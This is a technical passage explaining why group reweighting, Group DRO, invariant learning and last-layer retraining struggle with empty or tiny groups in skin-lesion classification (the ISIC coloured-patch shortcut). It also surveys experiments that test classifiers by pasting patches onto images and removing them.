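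This argument applies to networks of any kind. Let f be a classifier that ignores patches, and let f′ be one that gives the same output as f on images without a patch but calls every image with a patch benign with certainty. The two have equal losses on benign and malignant lesions without a patch, and f′ has zero loss on benign lesions with a patch, so f′ does at least as well as f in every group that has images. Its loss is therefore no higher than f's under any weighting of these groups, and its maximum group loss is no higher either, even though f′ misses every melanoma beside a patch.

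### Two populations behind the same archive

Even a more sophisticated training method could not reliably choose f over f′ from the same images and labels, because f′ would be the better classifier in some circumstances.

Two populations of patients can produce the same archive but need different classifiers. In population A, clinics put patches beside lesions regardless of diagnosis, and a melanoma beside a patch looks like any other melanoma. In population B, doctors put patches only beside lesions that an earlier examination has shown to be harmless, and they are almost never wrong. Suppose an archive's patch images all come from a study of healthy schoolchildren, and its other images come from patients without patches. Images of benign lesions with patches, benign lesions without patches and malignant lesions without patches can have exactly the same distributions in both populations,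 in which case the archive is the same too.

For example, suppose 1,000 lesions beside patches all look suspicious enough to get a logit of 2 in the small model. In population A, about 880 of them are malignant, and a classifier with v = −5 misses every one. In population B, perhaps 50 are malignant, and a classifier that ignores patches raises about 950 false alarms. A training method receives only the archive, so it must produce the same classifier in both cases (or the same range of classifiers, if it uses random numbers). No classifier suits both populations, and collecting a million more images from the same sources would not change that.

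Researchers have good reason to believe that ISIC resembles population A in the relevant respect, because they know why SONIC used the stickers and that a sticker does not make a lesion harmless. They know this from the archive's history and from medicine. They must add this knowledge to training in some form, such as a mask, an edited image or an explicit assumption, because reweighting existing groups cannot supply it.

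Causal inference has a name for the condition that ISIC violates. A researcher who wants to estimate a drug's effect from hospital records compares treated and untreated patients of the same kind. If no patient over 80 received the drug, the records cannot show what it does at that age. The overlap condition, also called positivity, rules this out by requiring that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving the drug and some chance of not receiving it:

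0 < P(treated | x) < 1

where x describes the patient. In ISIC, the patch takes the place of the treatment and the diagnosis takes the place of the patient's age. The probability of a patch given a malignant lesion is zero, so overlap fails. The resemblance extends to the arithmetic. A standard method for estimating drug effects divides each patient's outcome by the probability of the treatment that the patient received, and it breaks down at a probability of zero just as the reweighting factor does.

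The same condition appears in a proof in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). The paper studies predictors whose output stays the same when only an irrelevant attribute of the input changes, and shows when such a predictor has the lowest worst-case loss. The proof takes a competing predictor that uses the irrelevant attribute, finds the combinations of attribute and label on which the competitor does better, and flips their labels. The competitor must do worse on the flipped combinations, so it does worse on some test distribution, provided that those combinations can occur. In ISIC, the competitor is f′, which does better on benign lesions with patches. Flipping the label gives malignant lesions with patches, which have zero probability, so this step of the proof fails.

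### Why more environments do not help by themselves

Invariant learning attempts to avoid named groups by using differences between sources. It divides the data into environments, such as hospitals, and looks for features whose relation to the diagnosis is the same in all of them. The hope is that real signs of disease mean the same thing everywhere, while shortcuts vary from place to place. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, write the condition as

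P(Y | Φ(X), E = e) = P(Y | Φ(X), E = e′) for all environments e and e′

where Φ(X) stands for the features that the network extracts from image X, Y is the diagnosis and E the environment. Training adds a penalty for departures from this condition to the ordinary loss. One method, V-REx, penalises the variance of the loss across environments. Another, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), penalises an environment if multiplying the network's output by a constant would reduce the loss there.

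An invariance condition can expose a shortcut whose link to the diagnosis varies between hospitals. If 5% of lesions with patches were malignant at one hospital and 30% at another, the condition would penalize a network that relied on patches. In ISIC, however, none of the lesions with patches are malignant, wherever patches occur. If lesion features already satisfy the condition, adding the patch does not violate it. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if some part of the shortcut predicts the label equally well in every group or environment, the best predictor under the invariance condition will use it. They call the requirement that no such part exists "falsity exposure". Adding ten more hospitals would not meet this requirement if all ten had patches only beside benign lesions.

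The penalties can even encourage a network to use the patch. Suppose SONIC forms its own environment, in which every lesion is benign. A network that ignores patches might give these lesions a logit of −2.2, or a 10% probability of malignancy. Multiplying the logit by a number slightly above 1 would make the network more confident and reduce the loss, so IRM imposes a penalty. The penalty is (p·z)², where p is the probability and z is the logit, or about 0.05 here. If the network uses the patch and lowers the logit to −7.2, the penalty drops to about 0.00003. V-REx would instead penalise a much lower loss on SONIC than on the other environments, but it would do so even if the loss were lower only because the children's moles were easier to recognise. Neither penalty measures how the network classifies a melanoma beside a patch.

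### What Group DRO does on ISIC

Group DRO can still rebalance the three groups that have images. Benign lesions without a patch are most likely to benefit, because a network that associates patches with benign lesions may treat the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Two studies have measured the effect on ISIC.

Sohoni and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for 20 epochs, repeating each method ten times with different random seeds. They adapted the objective to the AUC: instead of comparing all three groups separately, they paired each benign group with all the malignant images and minimised the larger of the two average losses:

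max over benign groups c: (sum of losses over group c and all malignant images) / (n_c + n_malignant)

They also tested George, their own method for datasets without group labels. It trains an ordinary network, clusters each class by the network's learned features, and runs Group DRO on the clusters. These clusters separated images with and without patches almost perfectly. In the table, the AUC without patches compares all malignant lesions with benign lesions that have no patch. The AUC for biopsied lesions compares all malignant lesions with the harder benign cases that needed a laboratory examination.

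| Training method | AUC without patches | AUC for biopsied benign lesions | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.922 | 0.875 | 0.957 |
| George (clusters as groups) | 0.912 | 0.876 | 0.927 |
| Group DRO (true groups) | 0.923 | 0.875 | 0.933 |

Group DRO with the true groups left the AUC on images without patches almost unchanged and reduced the overall AUC by 0.024. Sohoni and colleagues report that it did not even significantly reduce the training loss on images without patches, although it was designed to do so. They suspect that the lesions in these images are inherently harder to classify, and that something other than the training objective, such as the network's capacity, may limit performance.

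The overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for the two benign groups, weighted by their shares of the benign images. Because 48% of the benign images have a patch, the AUC for malignant lesions against benign lesions with patches must have been about 0.99 under ERM and 0.94 under Group DRO. The whole loss in overall AUC came from the images with patches. Group DRO probably made the network rely less on the patch, or on the young moles and camera settings that accompany it.

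Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with a much smaller network trained from scratch (*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*). They used Group DRO as a baseline for methods that use masks, and they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to Group DRO because masks provide more information. The table gives mean accuracies (%) and standard deviations over three runs.

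| | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without patch | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 72.4 ± 4.0 |
| Benign with patch | 96.5 ± 2.4 | 63.2 ± 14.8 |
| Malignant (all without patch) | 79.6 ± 6.6 | 64.1 ± 5.6 |
| Average of the three groups | 77.3 ± 2.4 | 66.6 ± 5.4 |
| Worst group | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 58.5 ± 10.7 |

The worst-group figure for Group DRO is lower than any of the three group averages because the worst group can differ from run to run. Group DRO's gain of 2.6 points over ERM is small compared with the standard deviation of 10.7, so three runs are not enough to establish an improvement.

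The individual groups changed much more. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose by 16.5 points, but sensitivity fell by 15.5 points, or about 15 more missed cancers per 100. The average accuracy of these two patch-free groups rose only from 67.8% to 68.3%. Group DRO seems mainly to have made the network less likely to classify a patch-free lesion as malignant, without making it better at telling the two diagnoses apart. This agrees with the unchanged AUC in Sohoni and colleagues' experiment. A researcher could get much the same trade-off by raising the ERM model's threshold.

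Accuracy on benign lesions with patches dropped by a third, which also suggests that the network relied less on patches, although the result varied widely between runs. The network may now give higher malignancy scores to melanomas with patches too, which would make it safer. But it may instead have become worse at recognising children's moles, which Heo and colleagues note appear at a smaller scale and may be easier to classify even without the patch. The test images do not show which explanation is right, because neither study's scores include any malignant lesions with patches.

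Kumar and colleagues could measure accuracy on malignant lesions with patches only because they pasted patches onto malignant ISIC images and added some of the edited images to the training set. The group was therefore no longer empty when they trained the models. Group DRO classified 76% of the edited test images correctly, compared with 56% for ERM.

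## What happens when a group has only a few images

Adding a single image to an empty group removes the division by zero. If the ISIC data used by Nauta and colleagues contained one malignant lesion with a patch, that group would have a loss, Group DRO could give it a weight, and balanced reweighting would multiply the loss by about 5,450. That one photograph would then count as much as all 10,325 benign images without a patch. But a large network can bring the loss on one photograph close to zero by memorising it, which does not help it classify other melanomas beside patches.

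### Memorised images

The three-number model of the last section is too small to memorise anything. Suppose it also has an extra adjustable number m for each training image i:

zᵢ = w·sᵢ + v·aᵢ + b + mᵢ

In the earlier example, v = −5 gave a melanoma beside a patch a logit of −3 and a probability of malignancy of 0.05. If that image is in the training set, the derivative of its loss with respect to v is −0.95, which strongly favors raising v. If training instead raises m for this image to 8, the logit becomes 5 and the probability 0.993. The derivative shrinks to −0.007, so the image now has almost no effect on v, which is still −5. New images have no m, so a new melanoma with the same appearance and a patch still gets a probability of 0.05. A deep network has no separate memory terms, but its millions of parameters let it fit individual images in much the same way.

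Neither reweighting nor Group DRO corrects this, because both work with the training loss. A loss near zero stays small after reweighting unless the weight is enormous. Group DRO shifts weight from a memorised group to groups with higher losses, even though the classifier still fails on new images from the memorised group.

In their 2019 paper on Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues observed this memorisation in networks that they trained until the loss stopped falling. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are the smallest group, networks trained with ERM and with Group DRO both classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training images correctly, but only 41.1% of its test images. CelebA has 1,387 training images of blond men, so memorisation can also occur in groups with more than a thousand images.

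A year later, Sagawa and colleagues showed that larger networks can make the problem worse. They trained ResNet-10s of different widths on CelebA, reweighted so that all groups counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images and 25.6% of its test images. Wide networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group's test images, although their average accuracy was better.

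Their explanation is that training tends towards solutions that require less memorisation. A network that relies on the background in Waterbirds has to memorise only the 240 training images where bird and background do not match. A network that relies on the bird has to memorise every bird that is hard to recognise, which would be about 480 images if one in ten were hard. The background shortcut therefore requires less memorisation, and it requires even less when fewer images contradict it. Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples supported this explanation. When 90% of examples followed the shortcut, the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When only half followed it, large models did better than small ones.

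This suggests discarding images from the large groups, so that relying on the shortcut no longer greatly reduces how many images the network has to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network trained on the remaining images, less than 5% of the data, did about as well as a small network trained on all of it. Cutting every Waterbirds group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 of 4,795 images. With eight images in the smallest of four groups, 32 would remain.

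### Strong regularisation and a penalty for small groups

Another remedy is to prevent the network from fitting every training image. Sagawa and colleagues did this either by stopping training early or by strengthening the penalty on large parameters, λ·‖θ‖², where θ denotes the network's parameters. They raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The table gives worst-group test accuracies (%).

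| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

When regularisation stops a network from fitting every training image, ERM concentrates the errors in the smallest groups, where they barely affect the average loss. Regularisation alone therefore lowers accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly across groups.

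Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on waterbirds on land was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. The C/√n_g correction offsets this gap by adding more to the losses of smaller groups. With C = 2, the best value in validation, it adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Group DRO therefore keeps giving more weight to the smaller group until its training loss is about 0.23 below that of the larger one. The correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. With C = 4, the small groups improved while the large ones got worse.

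The researchers chose settings such as C by checking worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) reports 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set, more than twice as many as in the training set. The CelebA validation set has 182 blond men. A hospital with eight images of a rare combination doesn't have that many to set aside for validation, so these results show what regularisation can achieve when there are enough validation images to tune it properly.

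### Deep feature reweighting

DFR, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced, leaves most of the network alone. It rests on the idea that ERM learns to detect both the shortcut and the real signs of the class, but gives the shortcut too much weight in the last layer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on all the training images with ERM.
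2. Build a balanced set from images that the network has not seen, keeping every image of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
3. Discard the last layer, pass the balanced set through the rest of the network, and record the features h(x) that come out for each image x.
4. Train a new last layer on these features by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

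For two classes, the last step minimises

(1/|B|) Σ ℓ(u·h(x) + b, y) + λ·Σⱼ |uⱼ|

where B is the balanced set, |B| the number of images in it, and u the new weights. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the drawing and retraining ten times and averaged the weights, so that more of the images in the larger groups contributed. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% with ERM to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as Group DRO.

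They also tested whether a network learns the useful features when its training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, using a version of Waterbirds in which every bird matched its background. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when plain grey replaced the backgrounds, so it had learned to recognise birds. Another test used artificial images with a handwritten digit above a harder picture, and the two matched perfectly in training. Retraining recovered the harder feature well when the lower picture showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it showed a car or a truck. Telling a melanoma from a mole beside a bright patch may be closer to the car and truck case, although the patch-free images in ISIC do force a network to learn something about lesions. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features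 for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining on features from all layers.

With four groups, the balanced set can hold at most four times as many images as the smallest group. If the whole Waterbirds validation set is available, the limit is 532 images. If the smallest group has only eight images, the limit is 32, while the last layer of even a ResNet-18 receives 512 features. Countless weightings of those features then classify all 32 images perfectly, including many that still rely on the shortcut. For ISIC the limit is zero, so Le and colleagues had to paste patches onto malignant lesions before they could apply DFR.

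Balancing only the two classes avoids the limit, but it works less well when a group is rare within its class. LaBonte and colleagues retrained last layers this way and reached 92.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, about the same as the 92.4% they got with their own version of DFR. But the Waterbirds validation set already has each kind of bird equally often on land and water. On CelebA, where blond men are as rare in validation as in training, class balancing reached 73.7% and DFR reached 87.0%.

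### What a handful of test images can show

Small groups also make accuracy hard to measure. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is p and the test set has n independent images of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If a classifier's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of its measured accuracy on five images is 22 percentage points. Even a perfect score on five images cannot rule out an error rate of 45% at 95% confidence, because a classifier with that error rate would get all five right about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

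| Test images in the group | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Highest error rate compatible with no mistakes (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 points | 78% |
| 5 | 22 points | 45% |
| 20 | 11 points | 14% |
| 100 | 5 points | 3% |
| 300 | 3 points | 1% |

Taking the minimum over groups adds a downward bias. If a classifier is 80% accurate in all four groups and each has five test images, at least one group will score 60% or lower about 70% of the time, so the reported worst-group accuracy will usually understate the classifier's true accuracy. Including several images of the same lesion or patient worsens the problem, because they provide less information than the same number of independent cases.

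### Eight training images per small group

Most tests of Group DRO and DFR have used benchmarks with many more images than a rare combination in a hospital archive would have. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on much scarcer data. They used five image collections:

- Squares contains artificial images of a small square. The task is to tell whether the square is dark or bright, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
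- CelebA Smiling has portraits of people who are smiling or not, with a watermark whose opacity is the shortcut.
- CelebA Blond has portraits of people with and without blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's gender.
- Camelyon17 has microscope images of healthy tissue and breast cancer metastases. They come from two hospitals whose images differ in colour.
- Follicles has microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, and the shortcut is their size.

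Delzer and Bender made two versions of each of the first four, with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class follows the shortcut, which gives training groups of 392, 8, 8 and 392 images. In the asymmetric version, one class has the shortcut feature in half of its images and the other in 2%, which gives groups of 200, 200, 392 and 8. This is close to the ISIC pattern, except that the group that is empty in ISIC has eight images here. Each group with eight training images has only two validation images. Follicles keeps its natural proportions, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

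They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each of the nine datasets and then tried to correct each trained network. Besides DFR and Group DRO, they tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which act on the network's internal representation of the artifact, and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which adds edited images to the training set. Each cell below gives the average of the four group accuracies on the test images, followed by the worst-group accuracy, both in percent.

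| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
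| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
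| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Memorisation is clearest in the uncorrected networks. On symmetric Squares, the network correctly classified every training image, including those in the two groups that had only eight, but only 1.8% of new images in its worst group. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network correctly classified 99% of the validation images, nearly all of which followed the shortcut, but only 9.2% of test images in its worst group.

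Across the nine datasets, average group accuracy rose by a mean of 4.2 points with DFR, 6.6 with Group DRO, 10.6 with P-ClArC, 14.3 with RR-ClArC and 19.4 with CFKD. Part of CFKD's lead comes from extra information, because it needs a teacher to judge its edited images. Delzer and Bender used a network they had trained on balanced data as the teacher, in place of a human expert.

DFR and Group DRO also started at a disadvantage, because Delzer and Bender applied every method to an already trained network. DFR normally uses images that the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse 32 training images, which most of the networks already classified perfectly. The loss was therefore close to zero, and the last layer hardly changed. The Follicles results support this explanation. The balanced set there had 372 images, the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, and DFR raised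 worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. Group DRO had the same problem of low losses, although it could use all the training images and adjust every layer.

With eight images in a group instead of none, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 53.9% on symmetric Camelyon17 and from 12.0% to 58.8% on asymmetric Squares. It barely improved on CelebA Blond, where eight portraits cannot represent the variety of people in a group. In the asymmetric version, which is closest to ISIC, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy ranged from 42.7% to 75.6%, too low to rely on for a diagnosis.

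### Choosing a model with two validation images

Every method in the comparison requires choosing at least the number of training rounds. For every method except CFKD, Delzer and Bender kept the version with the best average group accuracy on the validation images. When a group has only two validation images, getting one more right or wrong changes that average by 12.5 points. A model that is right half the time on new images of the group has a 25% chance of classifying both correctly. If a search covers 20 such models and their results are independent, at least one will almost certainly classify both correctly.

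In the experiments, validation did not always identify the best model. P-ClArC requires a choice of network layer, and on asymmetric CelebA Blond, layer 1 did best on the validation images although layer 6 did best in testing. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model had an average group accuracy of 76.6% in testing, while a rejected model that differed in one setting would have reached 81.1%. Delzer and Bender suspect that Group DRO gave steadier results than RR-ClArC partly because it has fewer settings, which left fewer chances to pick a model that did well in validation by luck.

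Scarcity also makes it hard to identify the images in a small group. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy, a method that clusters heatmaps of the pixels behind each prediction, and obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a group that had 10, and only a fifth of the 30 belonged there. Yet Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on this dataset was 40.8% with the faulty labels and 4.8% with the correct ones. Correct labels should not lower accuracy this much, so the difference is probably due to chance in model selection.

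Some newer methods choose a model without group labels. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) describe one in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*. They divide the validation images into artificial environments according to the trained network's predictions, then keep the model with the best accuracy in its worst environment. The validation set must still contain enough images of the rare group to affect which model is chosen.

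### Seven artifacts and 256 groups

A group that looks large enough can split into tiny ones when researchers consider several artifacts at once. Each yes-or-no artifact doubles the number of groups, so k artifacts and two diagnoses give 2^(k+1) groups. Bissoto and colleagues annotated seven artifacts by hand in their earlier work, which gives 256 groups.

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, applied Group DRO to these groups, which they call environments. They trained models to separate melanomas from benign lesions, using 12,360 images from the ISIC 2019 competition. Networks trained on the earlier hand annotations supplied the artifact labels. Just over 90 of the 256 groups had any training images, leaving roughly 160 empty. An equal split would have put only about 48 images in each group.

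To measure how much a network relies on artifacts, the researchers built "trap sets". They divided the images so that an artifact that accompanies melanoma in the training set accompanies benign lesions in the test set, or the reverse. A bias level from 0 to 1 sets the probability that an image follows this rule instead of a random split. These are the correlations between each artifact and melanoma at the highest level:

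| Artifact | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| Hair | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| Gel borders | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Rulers | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Ink marks | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Coloured patches | −0.06 | −0.32 |

The correlation with melanoma changes sign between the training and test sets for five of the seven artifacts. For coloured patches it is negative in both sets, which is expected if the collection has few or no melanomas with patches. Without such images, no split can make patches accompany melanoma in the test set. A network that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion would therefore classify more accurately even in the trap test.

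The trap worked for rulers and dark corners. ERM reached an AUC of only 0.58, and a method that repeatedly switches off the most influential features during training reached 0.59. Group DRO reached 0.68. The shortcuts here are much weaker than in Delzer and Bender's study, so Group DRO's success with so many small groups does not contradict their results. With a correlation of 0.35, many melanomas still have no ruler and many benign lesions have one. These images are spread over dozens of groups, all of which provide evidence against relying on rulers.

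Model selection mattered here too. The researchers chose settings on validation images with the same bias as the training set, because they considered an unbiased validation set unrealistic. When they used information from the test set instead, the AUC rose to 0.77. That figure is a useful upper limit, but no one could choose settings this way in practice.

### Hiding the background at test time

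Bissoto and colleagues also changed the test images, with a procedure called NoiseCrop. It takes an outline of the lesion, replaces everything outside it with random coloured pixels, and crops and enlarges the image so that the lesion fills the frame. This hides rulers, patches and dark corners, along with the lesion's size. Training does not change. The AUCs at the highest bias level were:

| Training method | Original test images | NoiseCrop test images |
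|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.58 | just over 0.72 |
| Group DRO | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Hiding the background improved the ERM network by about 0.14, more than Group DRO did, and reduced Group DRO's advantage to about 0.02. The ERM network must therefore have learned useful features of lesions that the artifacts overrode, which agrees with what Kirichenko and colleagues found for birds. NoiseCrop needs an outline of each lesion but no images of a rare or missing group. It cannot remove hair or ink that lies across the lesion, and it also hides the surrounding skin.

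Results were much less clear on four collections from other sources, two of dermoscopic images and two of ordinary clinical photographs. Group DRO with NoiseCrop consistently beat ERM on one of the clinical collections, PAD-UFES-20, but did worse on the other three. Without NoiseCrop, Group DRO helped on the dermoscopic collection PH2 and, when the training bias was high, on Derm7pt's clinical photographs, but not on Derm7pt's dermoscopic images. PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink marks, both of which also occur in the training images, while Derm7pt has few dark corners and a different style of ruler. None of the four collections contains coloured patches. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to ignore particular artifacts without relying more on medically meaningful features in general.

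## Testing a model on a group that has no test images

The ISIC data contain no images of malignant lesions with patches, so testing how a classifier would treat them requires making such images. In 2021, Nauta and colleagues pasted patches beside malignant lesions in the test set, erased patches from images of benign ones, and compared the classifier's predictions before and after. The lesion and the classifier stay the same, so any change in the prediction comes from the edit.

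### Inserting and removing patches

Both edits start from patch masks that Rieger and colleagues had published. Nauta and colleagues used these masks to cut patches out of benign images, then pasted the patches into the 492 malignant test images. They discarded 131 of the resulting images because the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361. Keeping all 492 made no significant difference.

Erasing a patch requires inpainting, in which a network fills a masked area with plausible pixels. Nauta and colleagues started with an inpainting network pretrained on celebrity faces. To teach it to fill holes with skin, they trained it further on patch-free skin images with random ellipses cut out near the border. The published masks sometimes left a rim of the patch uncovered. The network could have used this rim to redraw the patch, so the researchers enlarged every mask slightly.

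They then calculated the mean absolute deviation (MAD) over the n edited images:

MAD = (1/n) Σᵢ | P(malignant | xᵢ′) − P(malignant | xᵢ) |

where xᵢ is the original image and xᵢ′ the edited one. MAD ignores the direction of a change, so they also counted how often the true diagnosis became less probable and how often the prediction crossed the threshold of 0.4. These are the results for the ordinary classifier:

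| | Malignant, patch inserted | Benign, patch removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the edit | 88.6% | 99.9% |
| Correct after the edit | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| MAD | 0.462 | 0.268 |
| True diagnosis less probable after the edit | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Classification changed | 69.5% | 21.1% |

The classifier's sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191 after patches were inserted, and its specificity fell from 0.999 to 0.788 after patches were removed. It detected about 320 of the 361 cancers in the original images but only about 69, or 78% fewer, when a patch lay beside them. The sampling error of the lower sensitivity is about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, but the figures come from a single trained network, and another training run might have given a different drop.

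In the removal test, the classifier still labelled most of the benign lesions correctly without the patch, so the patch was not its only evidence. It did much better on these lesions than on benign lesions that never had a patch, where its specificity was only 0.537. Erasing the patch accounts for 21 of the 46 points between 0.999 and 0.537. Much of the rest probably comes from other differences between the SONIC images and the rest of the archive, such as younger patients and a different camera. Nauta and colleagues also suggest that lesions with patches may be easier to recognise as benign.

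### Two checks on the edits

Erasing a patch could change a prediction because the classifier responds to the inpainted skin rather than to the patch's removal. To check this, Nauta and colleagues inpainted random ellipses in test images that had never contained a patch. Sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870 and specificity rose from 0.537 to 0.559. Both changes are small and reflect a shift towards benign predictions, whereas erasing patches shifted predictions towards malignant. Inpainting is therefore unlikely to have caused the higher malignancy scores.

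In a small fraction of the images, random inpainting lowered the predicted probability of malignancy by 0.2 or more. Often the ellipse had covered part of the lesion. In a few cases it had erased a ruler. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions in this dataset, so the model may be using them as another shortcut.

A pasted patch also hides the skin beneath it, which might have contained evidence of malignancy. Nauta and colleagues therefore filled the same areas of the same malignant images with inpainted skin instead of patches. If hiding the original skin had caused the large drops in the predicted probability of malignancy, inpainting should have caused similar drops. The probability changed far less, so the large drops came from the patch itself.

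Neither check tests whether a classifier reacts to a pasted patch because the combined image is unfamiliar. The patch can have unnaturally sharp edges or lighting that does not match the surrounding skin.

### A network that did not respond to pasted patches

Le and colleagues followed the same insertion method in 2023 and found no drop. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM, repeated the training with five random seeds, and obtained these accuracies (%) with standard deviations:

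| Group | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 94.3 ± 0.8 | 100 ± 0 |
| Malignant | 64.4 ± 1.4 | 65.0 ± 5.2 (pasted) |

Le and colleagues had 479 malignant test images with patches and 479 without. Their totals add up only if these are the same 479 lesions, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets cannot be hiding a drop. With five runs, the results are compatible with an average change of roughly 6 or 7 points in either direction, far less than the 69.5 points Nauta and colleagues measured. The larger standard deviation for images with patches suggests that the patch's effect varied from run to run.

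Two later experiments help narrow down the cause. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, reused the 361 edited images to test a network that scores an image by finding parts similar to ones it has learned. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, used the ResNet-50 again with a new split of the same image collection, and this time malignant lesions with patches were the worst group. The table compares accuracy on malignant lesions in all four experiments.

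| Experiment | Network | Layers trained | Without patch | With pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues, 2021 | VGG16 | final layers | 88.6% | 19.1% |
| Le and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-50 | all | 64.4% | 65.0% |
| Nauta and colleagues, 2023 | PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-tiny | all | 67.0% | 9.1% |
| Le and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-50 | all | about 67% (inferred) | 34.4% |

If accuracy on benign lesions was the same as in 2023, the overall average of 86.9% implies an accuracy of about 67% on malignant lesions without patches, a drop of more than 30 points.

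Architecture alone cannot explain the disagreement, because a ResNet-50 failed in 2024. Kirichenko and colleagues also used a ResNet-50, and it did badly when they trained it on Waterbirds without any exceptions to the shortcut. The VGG16's frozen layers cannot be the reason it failed either, since all of PIP-Net's layers were trained and it did even worse on the same images.

The threshold is not the explanation either. Nauta and colleagues used 0.4, and raising it to the more common 0.5 could not have increased the 19.1% of cancers that their VGG16 detected beside patches. Le and colleagues do not state a threshold. The low threshold helps explain why the VGG16 detected more cancers than Le and colleagues' network before the edit, as does the training recipe of Rieger and colleagues, which gives both classes equal weight in the loss. But PIP-Net detected 67.0% before the edit, close to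 the 64.4% of Le and colleagues' network, and still fell to 9.1%.

A threshold can still hide a moderate effect. If a patch lowered a melanoma's logit from 5 to 2, the probability of malignancy would fall from 0.993 to 0.88, and the classification would stay the same. Le and colleagues report accuracies rather than probabilities, so patches may have changed their network's probabilities without changing many classifications. They did find neurons that respond to patches, including some that respond to the lesion when there is no patch and to the patch when there is one. The network could therefore detect patches, but this doesn't show that it used them for its predictions.

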